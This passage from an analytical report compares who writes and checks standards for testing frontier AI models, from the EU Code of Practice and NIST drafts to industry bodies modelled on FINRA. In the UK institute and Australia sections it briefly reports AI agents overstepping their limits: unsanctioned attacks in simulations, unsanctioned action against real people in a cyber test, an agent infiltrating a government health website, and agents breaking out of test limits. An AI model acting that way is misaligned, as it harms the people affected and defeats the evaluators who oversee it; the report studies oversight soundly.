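- A published method raises an already tested model's score by 10 points or more, as Naptime did with GPT-4 Turbo.
- Two accredited laboratories test the same model and get results that chance is unlikely to explain.
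- The unaided success rate in a trial is less than half, or more than twice, what the annex assumed. The Hong trial would have met this condition.
- Somebody causes serious harm with a model's help by a route that the threat model left out.

Anyone, including developers and paid evaluators, should be able to submit evidence that a trigger has been met, and the standard-setting body should have to publish an answer within 30 days. If an annex expires before its replacement is ready, the old one could stay in force with a slightly stricter limit, such as 8 points instead of 10, so that developers don't gain from delay. The difference should be small, because otherwise committee members who favour strict limits would have a reason to stall.

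## Standards written by governments and publicly appointed experts

An annex that expires is useful only if somebody has the authority to replace it. Governments have set up several bodies that could do this, and have asked existing bodies to write AI standards. Nobody designed these processes around the four criteria, but we can still ask of each one who wrote the text, whom the writers heard from, who decided, what they published, and what happened to objections.

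### Thirteen experts and nearly a thousand participants

There is a good case that the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice was written independently. The European Commission appointed 13 experts to lead the drafting, according to CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code*. They ran four working groups, three on severe risks and one on transparency and copyright. The drafting began in September 2024 and involved nearly 1,000 participants from industry, civil society and universities, according to *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025).

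The experts published three drafts of the EU's Code of Practice, missed a May deadline, and published the final text on 10 July 2025, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, approved it that August, according to EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice*. Developers had no vote at any stage.

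Developers had more access than anyone else. The Commission announced at the start that, because the Code was for them, they would attend separate workshops with the experts in each round of drafting, and that all participants would get the minutes. Smaller workshops give each participant much more time to be heard. If everyone speaks equally, a two-hour meeting gives each of 1,000 people about seven seconds, but gives each of 15 companies eight minutes.

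In April 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, accused large technology companies of using this access to weaken the Code. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants to water down ambitions* quotes their finding that the companies had "structural advantages from early on in the process". Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* cites a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". Kroet (2025) reports in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that the US government's mission to the EU also sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code. In June, Nemitz and Oueslati wrote that the Commission was again giving a few leading American companies privileged access as the drafting was about to end.

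This is good evidence that developers had more access, but weaker evidence that they changed the text. The third draft did move large-scale discrimination from the risks that every developer had to assess to a list of risks to consider. Assessments of biological, chemical and cyber risks stayed compulsory. Lobbying may have caused the change, or the experts may have decided that the evidence for this risk was too weak. If the experts had published each comment with their response, outsiders could better judge which explanation is right.

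The timing of the meetings also matters. Other participants can respond to what a company said at a workshop if they see the minutes before the next draft, but not to what it said privately in the last weeks, when no further draft is coming.

Developers could also pressure the Commission by refusing to sign the Code, which is voluntary. The Commission would have been embarrassed if few companies had adopted it. Meta refused in July 2025. A balance rule would not have limited this leverage, which doesn't depend on seats or votes. The AI Act limits it somewhat, because developers that don't sign must still obey the law.

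In June 2025 the two groups complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, about conflicts of interest in the making of the Code. They said the Commission had failed to respond to their concerns, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025). The Commission's original reason for the workshops was that developers would have to apply the Code. That justifies asking developers whether a test is workable, but not giving them more time than biologists or public health officials to discuss how much risk is acceptable.

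The Code meets the criterion of independent experts. It also had broad input, although it is easier to tell who employed the participants than which scientific disciplines they came from. Developers had no formal power to decide, but their access and their option to refuse gave them more influence than the rules did. The Code is weakest on precision because it relies on words such as "appropriate" and lets developers set their own thresholds.

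### The vote that European standards bodies may skip

CEN and CENELEC, two of the three bodies that write harmonised standards for the EU, set up a joint committee on AI called JTC 21 in 2021. The European Commission asked them for standards on high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes systems for screening job applicants and scoring credit. These standards won't explain how to test a general-purpose model for help with biological weapons, but they show what can happen to an elaborate procedure under a deadline.

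Participation in JTC 21 is unusually broad. CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards* reports that a meeting in Norway in May 2025 involved more than 300 experts from 24 countries, alongside over 1,000 specialists from national committees. Organisations that represent small businesses, consumers and workers also take part. This breadth slowed the work. In slides for the Council of the EU, CEN and CENELEC explained that consensus is slow and that many of the experts had never drafted a standard. The standards were due in August 2025, but Euronews (2025) reported that by April of that year the two bodies expected the work to run into 2026.

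In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted what they called exceptional and temporary measures to make the standards available by the end of 2026. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The boards also shortened the approval procedure. Normally, national members vote and comment on a draft in a public Enquiry, the drafters revise it, and the members hold a Formal Vote on the revised text. Under the new procedure, if the Enquiry vote is positive, CEN and CENELEC can publish the standard without the Formal Vote.

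Suppose most members approve a draft at the Enquiry, but one national body notices that the required test leaves out an important group of users. Under the normal procedure, the drafters could correct this and members could check the correction before the standard came into use. Under the shorter procedure, the drafters would leave the correction to the next version, and companies would follow the flawed text until then. A member who wanted the correction first would have to vote against the whole draft.

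MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is 'exceptional,' EU standard-setters say* (2025) reports that several key people in the process opposed the change. CEN and CENELEC replied to critics that the working groups would still see each draft and that the Enquiry would remain open to everyone. This is a fair defence of the small drafting group, since a few people usually write more clearly than 300, but it is less convincing on the Formal Vote, which lets members check whether the drafters took their objections seriously. Choosing experts who are "already active" also favours people whose employers can pay for a lot of committee work.

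The boards had also postponed new proposals not directly linked to the Commission's request, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025). A proposal for a standard on dangerous capabilities would probably have had to wait.

The deadline later moved. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) notes that the Commission proposed a package to simplify digital rules in November 2025. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the resulting law had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. CEN and CENELEC couldn't have relied on a postponement when they shortened the procedure. But a standards body that drops a vote to meet a deadline should restore the vote automatically if the deadline moves.

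### Experts whose employers the Commission can't name

Corporate Europe Observatory also complained to the Ombudsman about JTC 21, and the European Commission answered this complaint at length. The group argued that a few large companies dominated the work. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, and to make consultants disclose their clients. It cited *James Elliott Construction*, a 2016 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and argued that people should be able to find out who wrote the laws they must follow.

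The Ombudsman opened an inquiry in September 2025, after finding that an earlier reply from the European Commission had not fully dealt with the issues. In its new reply, the Commission accepted that it must monitor the work on the standards in detail and assess them when they are finished. Seven of its officials attend JTC 21 as observers and do not draft or vote. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards. CEN and CENELEC must also report every six months on how they have involved small businesses and civil society.

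But the Commission had told the group in August 2025 that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. It also described standardisation as a private, market-driven activity based on consensus, and said it had no power to interfere with technical content that met the legal requirements.

This reply addresses the quality of the finished text better than the influence of its drafters. Officials can spot a clause that contradicts the law, but they will find it much harder to spot that the drafters chose the more lenient of two defensible methods, just as reviewers of drug trials could not find what made sponsored results more favourable. No one can apply a balance rule without knowing who the members work for. Some experts may have good reasons to want privacy, such as fear of harassment, but a published count of members by type of employer would not identify anyone.

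According to ETUC, all of JTC 21's ongoing projects are confidential, so outsiders can check little of its work. The committee does well on breadth, but outsiders cannot establish whether it meets the criteria on independent experts and interested parties. Its precision will depend on the finished standards.

### A draft that leaves out the methods

In the United States, NIST announced a "zero drafts" project in March 2025, in which it writes the first version of a standard with help from the public and then gives it to a private standards body. NIST's *Outline* (2025) describes one such draft, on the testing, evaluation, verification and validation of AI.

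Anyone could comment by email, in any format, and the comments became part of the public record. Organisations could also collect views at their own listening sessions. Taking part in these ways costs a small charity much less than years of committee membership. NIST planned to submit the draft to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in international work on AI standards. If the international committee took it up, NIST would have no more influence over the text than any other contributor. The most open stage of the process would therefore come before the decisions, which would be made in committees that don't normally publish their working drafts.

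The *Outline* contains no thresholds, sample sizes or required methods. NIST explains that methods for testing AI are changing too quickly to standardise in detail, and that organisations test for different purposes. A company choosing software needs different evidence from an official deciding whether a model is safe to release. NIST also doubts that evaluators can establish some properties of large language models with complete certainty, or that they can test a model part by part, as engineers do with many other systems.

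The draft would instead provide a common vocabulary and a procedure for choosing methods. For example, it defines testing as a strictly specified, repeatable measurement, and treats it as only one way to evaluate a model. By this definition, a set of virology questions with an answer key is a test. Deciding whether the score means the model is dangerous is part of a wider evaluation, which may also need interviews with experts or a trial with novices.

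NIST's draft meets the criterion of broad input better than most, but NIST deliberately left it too general to meet the criterion of precision. That caution is reasonable, since a mistaken sample size in an international standard could take years to correct. However, a developer could follow every step in the draft and still choose its own threshold, comparison group and level of elicitation.

Somebody will eventually supply the missing methods. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the industry body that leading developers support, asked NIST for an appendix with separate guidance on advanced general-purpose models and recommended that NIST draw on the Forum's own technical reports. It also asked NIST to distinguish a model from the finished system around it, explain how to measure "marginal risk", and require help from specialists such as virologists with laboratory experience.

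Most of these requests would improve the draft. A general framework for AI testing offers little guidance on weapons, and developers know more than NIST about how their safeguards change a model's behaviour. The request for domain experts also supports the criterion of broad scientific input, although the Forum doesn't mention statisticians or measurement specialists in its letter.

To measure marginal risk, the Forum wants evaluators in many cases to compare a model with other available applications and resources, including tools that don't use AI. If those applications include older models, small increases in risk can add up unnoticed. If the limit were a 10-point increase in novices' success, five successive models that each added 4 points over the one before would all pass, even though the fifth would raise success by 20 points compared with having no AI. NIST could avoid this by using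 a fixed baseline like OpenAI's.

A public agency can adopt an industry's methods without losing its independence, as long as it also consults people who have no stake in those methods. But if the Forum's reports are the only detailed source, its members' current practice could become an international standard without anyone comparing it with an alternative.

It would also be hard to tell whether such a standard had worked. *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026), a report that NIST commissioned, notes that there is no formal or shared method for measuring whether AI standards achieve their goals. Lane proposes identifying a comparison group and collecting measurements before and after a standard takes effect. This could show whether a biological testing standard leads laboratories to run larger trials, but probably not whether it prevents attacks.

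NIST has started testing models on data that developers can't see. Its voluntary programme begins with quantum science, genomics and video for public safety, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* (July 2026). These tests don't measure dangerous capabilities, but NIST would need the same infrastructure to test for those on unseen data. NIST also says that publishing a result does not mean the government approves the product, which should make it harder for companies to present a score as an official safety certificate.

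### The American testing centre

Within NIST, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) works most directly on dangerous capabilities. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until the Trump administration replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official language. CAISSI evaluates advanced models for the government, so it is well placed to develop an evaluation standard.

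Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts the budget of CAISI, the U.S. government's AI standards center, at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. A new director lost the job within days in April 2026, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director. In August, members of Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing reports on the safety of particular models.

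Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre, but an earlier report is consistent with their account. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, The Information reported in October that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to two officials there, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department, which includes NIST.

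CAISSI still publishes advice for developers, some of it good, but it has stopped publishing the test results that would let outsiders judge particular models. On 16 October, CAISSI, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents break out of the limits on a test. Members of a NIST consortium commented on the text, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the practices include hiring independent outside evaluators and telling the public about incidents as early as feasible.

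CAISI's budget comes from the government, so developers can't threaten to stop paying it. It therefore looks more independent of companies than many private evaluators. But if the administration dislikes its findings, its leaders can lose their jobs, its budget can shrink and its reports can stay unpublished. Its director has much the same reason to be cautious as a private evaluator who hopes for access to the next model.

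An administration may also want a particular result. President Trump has said he wants the United States to dominate AI, and a finding that the leading American model is dangerous would be awkward for him. A different administration might want a harsh result for a company that had criticised it. No public evidence shows that anyone has altered a CAISI finding for either reason, but outsiders would struggle to detect such a change if the reports are no longer published and the reporting line is informal.

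### Which decisions belong to politicians

Some people the Associated Press interviewed thought that closer ties to the president could bring CAISSI more prominence and perhaps more money. There is also a democratic argument for political control, since a threshold is a judgement about acceptable risk and voters can remove a president but not an expert committee.

This is a good argument for letting elected politicians choose the threshold in public, but not for letting them influence the measurement in private. Suppose a trial finds that a model's uplift is 18 points, and the limit is 10. A president who considers the model worth the risk could announce a new limit of 20, and voters and opponents could argue about it. If officials instead persuade the testing centre to let the comparison group use last year's chatbot, the measured uplift might fall to 8 points, and the model would pass without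 voters knowing that anyone had made a decision.

Government statistics have a similar problem, since ministers care about unemployment figures. Many statistical offices publish a calendar of release dates in advance, so that nobody can delay bad figures without being noticed. This protects the figures better than it protects the people who produce them. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after the bureau published a weak jobs report.

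A testing centre could commit to publishing a summary of each evaluation within, say, 30 days of a model's release, with hazardous details removed. A director with a fixed term and a budget set for several years would have less to fear from an unwelcome result. The centre could also keep a public record of its contacts with ministers and officials about particular models. These rules would make interference easier to see, though they would not stop a determined government.

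### What ten governments could agree on

National testing centres have used different methods, which makes their results hard to compare. OpenAI and Anthropic have both objected to this, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is trying to align the methods. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. China is not a member, although Chinese companies make some of the most capable models that anyone can download.

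Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guidance, *Best Practice*, in July 2026, when they also met industry leaders and civil society organisations in Seoul. *Best Practice* is for third-party evaluators who run existing tests that a computer can mark. It draws on guidance that NIST had released for public comment, so people outside government had some chance to influence it indirectly.

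Much of the advice is specific enough to be useful. Evaluators should define what they want to measure before choosing a test. They should use the same scoring rules for every model, but may need different prompts to get the best performance from each. They should record any changes to their prompts or scoring, why they made them, and how the results changed. They should also check a sample of the automatic marks against human judgements. The guidance warns that automatic marking can tempt evaluators to measure whatever a computer can score instead of what they care about.

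A laboratory could use this advice to run a set of written virology questions, but not the trial with novices, because human uplift studies are outside its scope. The advice also excludes attempts to get round a model's safeguards, tests of agents that act over many steps, and tests of how a model tends to behave. It doesn't cover how to interpret results, so two laboratories that followed it might both report a score of 60% and disagree about whether that score showed a dangerous capability.

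Those exclusions are understandable in a first document, and some tests of agents are still at an early stage. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who has studied them, told the Associated Press that checking only whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake it made along the way. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that the Network will work on agents next.

The limits may also reflect what governments can agree on. Governments can share a method for checking automatic marks without conceding anything, but a common threshold could restrict one country's companies more than another's. NIST (2026) wrote that CAISSI, under its former name, would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network. Every member presumably does the same for its own country. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* reports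 that the UK has coordinated the Network since December 2025, when the Network dropped "Safety Institutes" from its name.

Government scientists wrote the Network's guidance, so no developer had a deciding role. It is more precise than NIST's *Outline* about how to conduct a test, but it can't be used to decide whether a model has passed. France's institute separately advises evaluators with little money to start by asking which decision a test will inform and which results would change it. The Network would have to answer those questions before its guidance could become a full evaluation standard.

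### A British institute that needs American models

On 12 October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute set out which technical practices it thinks frontier AI developers most urgently need and how it would develop them "with industry and others", as the UK AISI index of publications puts it. It has more resources for this than any of its counterparts in the Network are known to have. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reports that it has about 100 employees and £360 million in government funding. Its staff come from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, so they cover more of the relevant disciplines than a typical committee of engineers.

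The institute also has a record of publishing uncomfortable findings. In September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. It has also disclosed a failure in one of its own cyber tests, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Disclosing the failure makes the institute easier to trust, but the incident shows that government evaluators need outside scrutiny for the same reasons as private ones.

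Working with developers is sensible, because practices for securing a model or monitoring its agents have to fit the developers' systems. But the institute also depends on these companies for access to their models. Britain has no major developer of its own, and the institute tests models under voluntary agreements, so a company that disliked a draft practice on elicitation could offer less testing time or a more limited version of its next model. The institute could reduce this risk by taking evidence from developers in public and leaving the final wording to people who don't negotiate access.

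The institute's access to new models also depends on the American government. According to Politico's sources, cited in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the White House asked the two companies in September 2026 not to share new models with the institute until American authorities had tested them. The request reportedly came from the office of the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, one of the two officials CAISSI's staff would report to. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from all testers outside the United States.

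By October the institute was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was confident that this would continue, but said that anyone relying on another country's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. A British standard requiring 20 days of testing before release would have little effect if the US government could decide when testing began.

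### The six processes compared

| Process | Independent experts | Broad scientific input | No deciding role for interested parties | Requirements an outsider can check | Covers dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes | Mostly | Formally, but developers had extra access and could refuse to sign | Few | Yes |
| CEN-CENELEC standards | Can't be established | Yes | Can't be established | Depends on the final texts | No |
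| NIST zero draft | Yes, at the first stage | Yes | Yes, until private committees take over | No, by design | Only in general terms |
| CAISSI | Independent of companies, less so of the White House | Some, through a consortium | Yes, as far as companies are concerned | No published threshold | Yes |
| International Network guidance | Government scientists | Partly | Yes | For running a test, but not for interpreting it | Only automated tests |
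| UK best-practice plan | Government scientists | Potentially | Depends on the role given to developers | Not yet | Yes |

The standards bodies with the most developed rules on consultation and voting are working on subjects other than dangerous capabilities. The processes that cover dangerous capabilities are newer and rely more on the good judgement of whoever runs them. Of the six, only the EU Code is backed by a law that requires developers to assess severe risks, and developers still choose the thresholds.

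### Australia's unfinished rules

Australia may become the next country to make testing compulsory. On 10 November 2026 its government announced that it would legislate safety and security standards for every frontier AI company that operates there. Under the plan, described in Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), companies would have to manage serious risks, secure their models, publish safety frameworks, report incidents quickly and allow independent evaluation. A new regulator would enforce these duties with significant penalties, and the Australian AI Safety Institute would provide technical expertise.

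The government had a recent reason to act, since an OpenAI agent had infiltrated one of its health websites. It released recommendations from a review of that incident on the same day. A parliamentary committee had also recommended each of the six announced duties in an October letter, before finishing its own inquiry, with a full report due by 30 November. An elected parliament would therefore help choose the aims, which is how product standards are supposed to work.

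A legal duty to allow independent evaluation would also give evaluators a right of access, which neither the British institute nor private evaluators can secure by agreement. But the government has not yet decided how much access evaluators would get, how it would protect trade secrets, which companies count as frontier developers, or what counts as a serious risk. Piper Alderman expects consultation to settle these points, which will determine how much the duties require in practice.

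Australia is a small market, so a company that found the rules too demanding could release its models there later or not at all. The Australian regulator would have a stronger position if several countries required the same tests. The obvious sources of shared tests are the Network, to which Australia belongs, and the UK. Australia and the UK agreed in May 2026 to develop best practice for evaluations, according to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks*. Neither the Network nor the UK has yet published a standard for uplift trials or a threshold for biological help. If the Australian law takes effect before they do, the regulator will have to write its own or start from what the developers have written.

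## Standards bodies run or funded by AI companies

If the Australian regulator starts from what developers have written, it will probably turn first to the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Members fund the Forum through fees, and their representatives sit on its board. In July 2026 TechCentral described Elon Musk's xAI as the only major frontier developer outside it.

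### A forum that describes what its members do

In 2025 the Forum published two technical reports, one on how developers design, run and interpret tests for dangerous capabilities and the other on how they can use outside assessors. Neither report sets a threshold, and members have not promised to follow either one.

Describing a practice is much easier than setting a standard. Suppose the six developers in a standards body spend 20, 40, 60, 100, 200 and 400 hours on elicitation for their biology tests. The body can truthfully report that its members spend between 20 and 400 hours, and every member already fits that description. A standard would have to name a minimum, and any minimum above 20 hours would oblige at least one member to do more. A body that depends on its members for money and direction will find it hard to choose a number that embarrasses one of them.

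The Forum's reports are still useful, because rival companies seldom compare their methods in public. They could also gain some legal weight, because the EU Code of Practice defines best practice by what developers accept. A developer could therefore cite a Forum report as evidence that its tests met the Code. The Forum's members would then have influenced a legal requirement without anyone outside the industry approving the report.

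### The plan that Hassabis proposed

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind and now its chair (The National, *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology*, 2026), proposed something closer to a real standard-setting body. His proposal, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, asks the United States to create a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American brokers under government oversight. Most of the money would probably come from AI companies, because testing needs expensive staff and computing power.

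The body would write the test protocols and work with federal agencies and national laboratories on tests relevant to national security. It would also choose benchmarks, and any model that scored high enough on them would count as "Frontier-class". At first, developers would voluntarily submit such models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the protocol had proved "effective and robust", models might have to pass before deployment in the United States. The body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) leads with this power.

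Several details of Hassabis's proposal need tightening. Developers would hand over a model "up to 30 days" before release. The full 30 days contain about 21 working days, just enough to meet the 20 business days that AEF-1 recommends, but a developer that handed over its model two days before release would also comply. Hassabis doesn't specify who would decide when the protocol is ready to become compulsory. His definition of a frontier model could also miss a small model trained on viral genomes, which might do badly on general benchmarks but still help an attacker. The body could prevent this by including biological tests among the benchmarks that define the category.

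It is unclear how much of the board would be independent. Hassabis's own text promises only a board that "includes" independent technical experts and open-source representatives, while TechCentral describes a "majority-independent board of technical experts", with industry, government and open-source representatives alongside. A board of 11 with two independent experts, one open-source representative and eight company executives would fit Hassabis's text but not TechCentral's description.

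Hassabis plans for the body to become less dependent on developers. It would consult them on the first tests but later build its own held-out tests and revise them, perhaps every quarter. This order is practical because a new body has no tests of its own, but it would give developers the most influence over the first thresholds, which later revisions would start from.

Several of Hassabis's rivals welcomed the plan. In *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*, Peers lists Sam Altman of OpenAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft among its supporters, and Musk called it a good starting point. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had argued in June for a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with legal power to block unsafe models. The chief executives therefore agreed that somebody should test their models before release, but not on who should decide whether a model can be released.

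### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

On 15 September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body that grew out of Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). More specific reports about the body rely on unnamed sources.

The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on 24 September, citing "people familiar with the matter", that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, gave its tentative name as the Standards Authority for Frontier AI but noted that her publication had not verified the report.

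The same sources explained why the companies dropped federal oversight. The White House had drafted an executive order for a joint public and private regulator, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The order stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed new rules. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved. If this account is right, self-regulation was the companies' second choice.

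The Authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and certify auditors. It would also specify how developers should carry out their existing promises. This could be valuable because many of them are vague. The working group had not decided whether the Authority would run tests itself or how it would divide the work with CAISI, the American government's testing centre.

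The working group had discussed several prominent people for the leading posts, including Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. Its possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, though it had not yet approached everyone on its list. Both know the subject very well, but Barnes leads METR, an evaluator that the Authority might certify, and Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which is tied to one of the three sponsors. Appointing distinguished people wouldn't make the Authority independent if the sponsors could dismiss them, so its rules on appointment and removal will matter more than who fills the posts.

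### What the SEC can do to FINRA

Both plans borrow from FINRA, a private nonprofit funded by the firms it regulates. Its independence depends on several rules working together. More than 3,000 firms contribute, so FINRA can punish a large one without endangering its budget. An AI body with three equal sponsors would lose a third of its income if one withdrew over an unwelcome result.

FINRA's bylaws require more public governors than industry governors on its board. The usual board has 22 members: 11 public governors, 10 from the industry and the chief executive. Public governors may not have a material business relationship with a broker. If everyone votes, the 10 industry governors need at least two others for a majority.

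The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA. FINRA has to file proposed rules with the SEC, which publishes them for comment and can reject most of them. The SEC can also add to FINRA's existing rules or delete parts of them, and it can reduce or cancel a penalty when a firm appeals. In serious cases it can remove FINRA's officers.

FINRA has power over firms because federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities with the American public to join it. A firm that FINRA expels therefore generally loses its business. A developer expelled from a voluntary AI standards body could go on selling its model.

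| Safeguard | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | Standards Authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | Fees from more than 3,000 firms | Mostly from AI companies | Three sponsoring companies; terms unknown |
| Board | More public than industry governors | Includes independent experts; a majority, according to TechCentral | Unknown |
| Membership | Compulsory | Voluntary at first, possibly compulsory later | Undecided |
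| Government control of rules | SEC can reject or change them | Federal oversight, with no powers specified | None |
| Appeal against a decision | To the SEC, then the courts | Not described | Not described |
| Penalty for breaking the rules | Fines, suspension or expulsion | Exclusion from the US market, if testing becomes compulsory | Not set out |

Like FINRA, the Authority would be funded by industry, but current reports suggest it would have no government supervisor, which could limit what it can legally do. In November 2024 a federal appeals court blocked FINRA from expelling the brokerage Alpine before the SEC reviewed the decision. The court reasoned that a private body probably can't exercise so much government power unsupervised. If Congress made the Authority's tests compulsory, companies that failed them could make the same argument.

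Competition law is another difficulty. American courts are suspicious of rivals who agree to delay their products. FINRA has some protection from competition lawsuits because the SEC supervises it. Without similar supervision, the Authority would take a legal risk by organising the slowdown that Hassabis had in mind.

Even the full set of safeguards has failed. Allen Stanford sold investors about $7 billion of fraudulent certificates of deposit, partly through a firm that FINRA regulated. In 2009, a committee of FINRA's board found that the regulator and its predecessor had received credible warnings from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005. Investors and former employees could warn FINRA, but an AI standards body would rarely hear from the people put at risk by a lenient test of a model's biology capabilities.

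### An independent board, as in accounting

A standards body modeled more closely on FINRA would also have a federal supervisor, as FINRA has in the SEC. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues that this is now a problem. He reads the Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* to mean that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve now answers to the White House. A president who disliked a test result could therefore dismiss the officials who oversaw the body that ran the test.

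Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, prefers the model of international accounting standards. In 1973 the accounting profession's organisations set up a committee to write these standards, and for a quarter of a century it was, in his word, a "club". The SEC refused to recognise the committee's standards unless the committee changed. In 2001 a new board replaced it. The board's full-time members gave up their positions at firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. Since 2009 a group of securities regulators has held a veto over appointments but no power over the standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use the standards.

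For AI, Gadinis wants a similar board to write the standard and a separate group of auditors to check that developers follow it. This would answer the main objection to the Standards Authority, because companies would provide the funding without making the decisions. The board would also be better protected from a single government's influence than a FINRA for AI would be.

The accounting precedent is weaker than he suggests in two respects. One is that companies can influence a board through politicians even when every member is independent of industry, as was the case throughout the dispute over stock options. In 1993 the board that writes American accounting standards proposed that companies deduct the value of employees' stock options from reported profits. Technology companies, which paid many of their staff in options, campaigned against the rule. In May 1994 the Senate voted 88 to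 9 to urge the board to drop it, and by the end of the year the board had done so. It made the deduction compulsory only in 2004, after the fraud at Enron had changed the politics.

Accounting boards decide how to measure profit, not how much profit a company must make. An AI board that set a limit of 10 points on uplift would be deciding how much risk the public should run. Accounting boards are a better precedent for an AI board that decides only how to measure uplift. Such a board could set the comparison group, the level of elicitation and the statistical rule, and leave the limit to a legislature.

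Setting up an accounting-style board also requires someone with the power to insist on it. The accounting standards body reformed because the SEC could keep its standards out of the world's largest capital market. A government could similarly refuse to accept results from an AI standards body until the sponsors gave up control, but this would work only if developers needed the government's acceptance. The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must to build trust* reports that Amandeep Singh Gill, the United Nations' technology envoy, wants minimum standards for AI testing that resemble accounting standards, and certified auditors to apply them. He can recommend this to member states, but he cannot shut developers out of a market if they refuse.

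### Who writes and who checks under the accord and SB 813

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on "Super Intelligence". The 308-word accord leaves companies to follow safety protocols and set up internal teams to monitor themselves, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026). David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI's safety team, told the newspaper that the accord was "no substitute for hard law".

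At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of December and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also aim to have an independent committee of each company's own board review its compliance by that January date. On this timetable, auditors could start work a month before the standards exist.

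Under the accord, therefore, the companies write the standards and also choose and pay the auditors who check compliance. Gujarat's factories also chose and paid their auditors before the experiment there, and those auditors missed or hid most of the violations. AI companies may choose more honest auditors, but the announced terms give them no reason to.

SB 813, a bill that California state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, took a different approach. Under the original version, the state's attorney general would license private organisations to certify AI models and could withdraw their licences. Each organisation would both propose its own safety requirements and check developers against them. Certified developers would gain a defence against some lawsuits.

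This design lets developers choose the most lenient organisation, which they could not do with a single body. If one organisation restricts models that raise novices' success by 10 points and another allows up to 20, a developer with a 15-point model will go to the second. The stricter organisation then loses income and has a reason to relax its limit. The attorney general could prevent this by setting a common minimum, but would need technical staff to write it. In September 2026, Gadinis observed that California had just registered its inspectors and asked what standard they were supposed to apply.

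### The case for letting the industry do it

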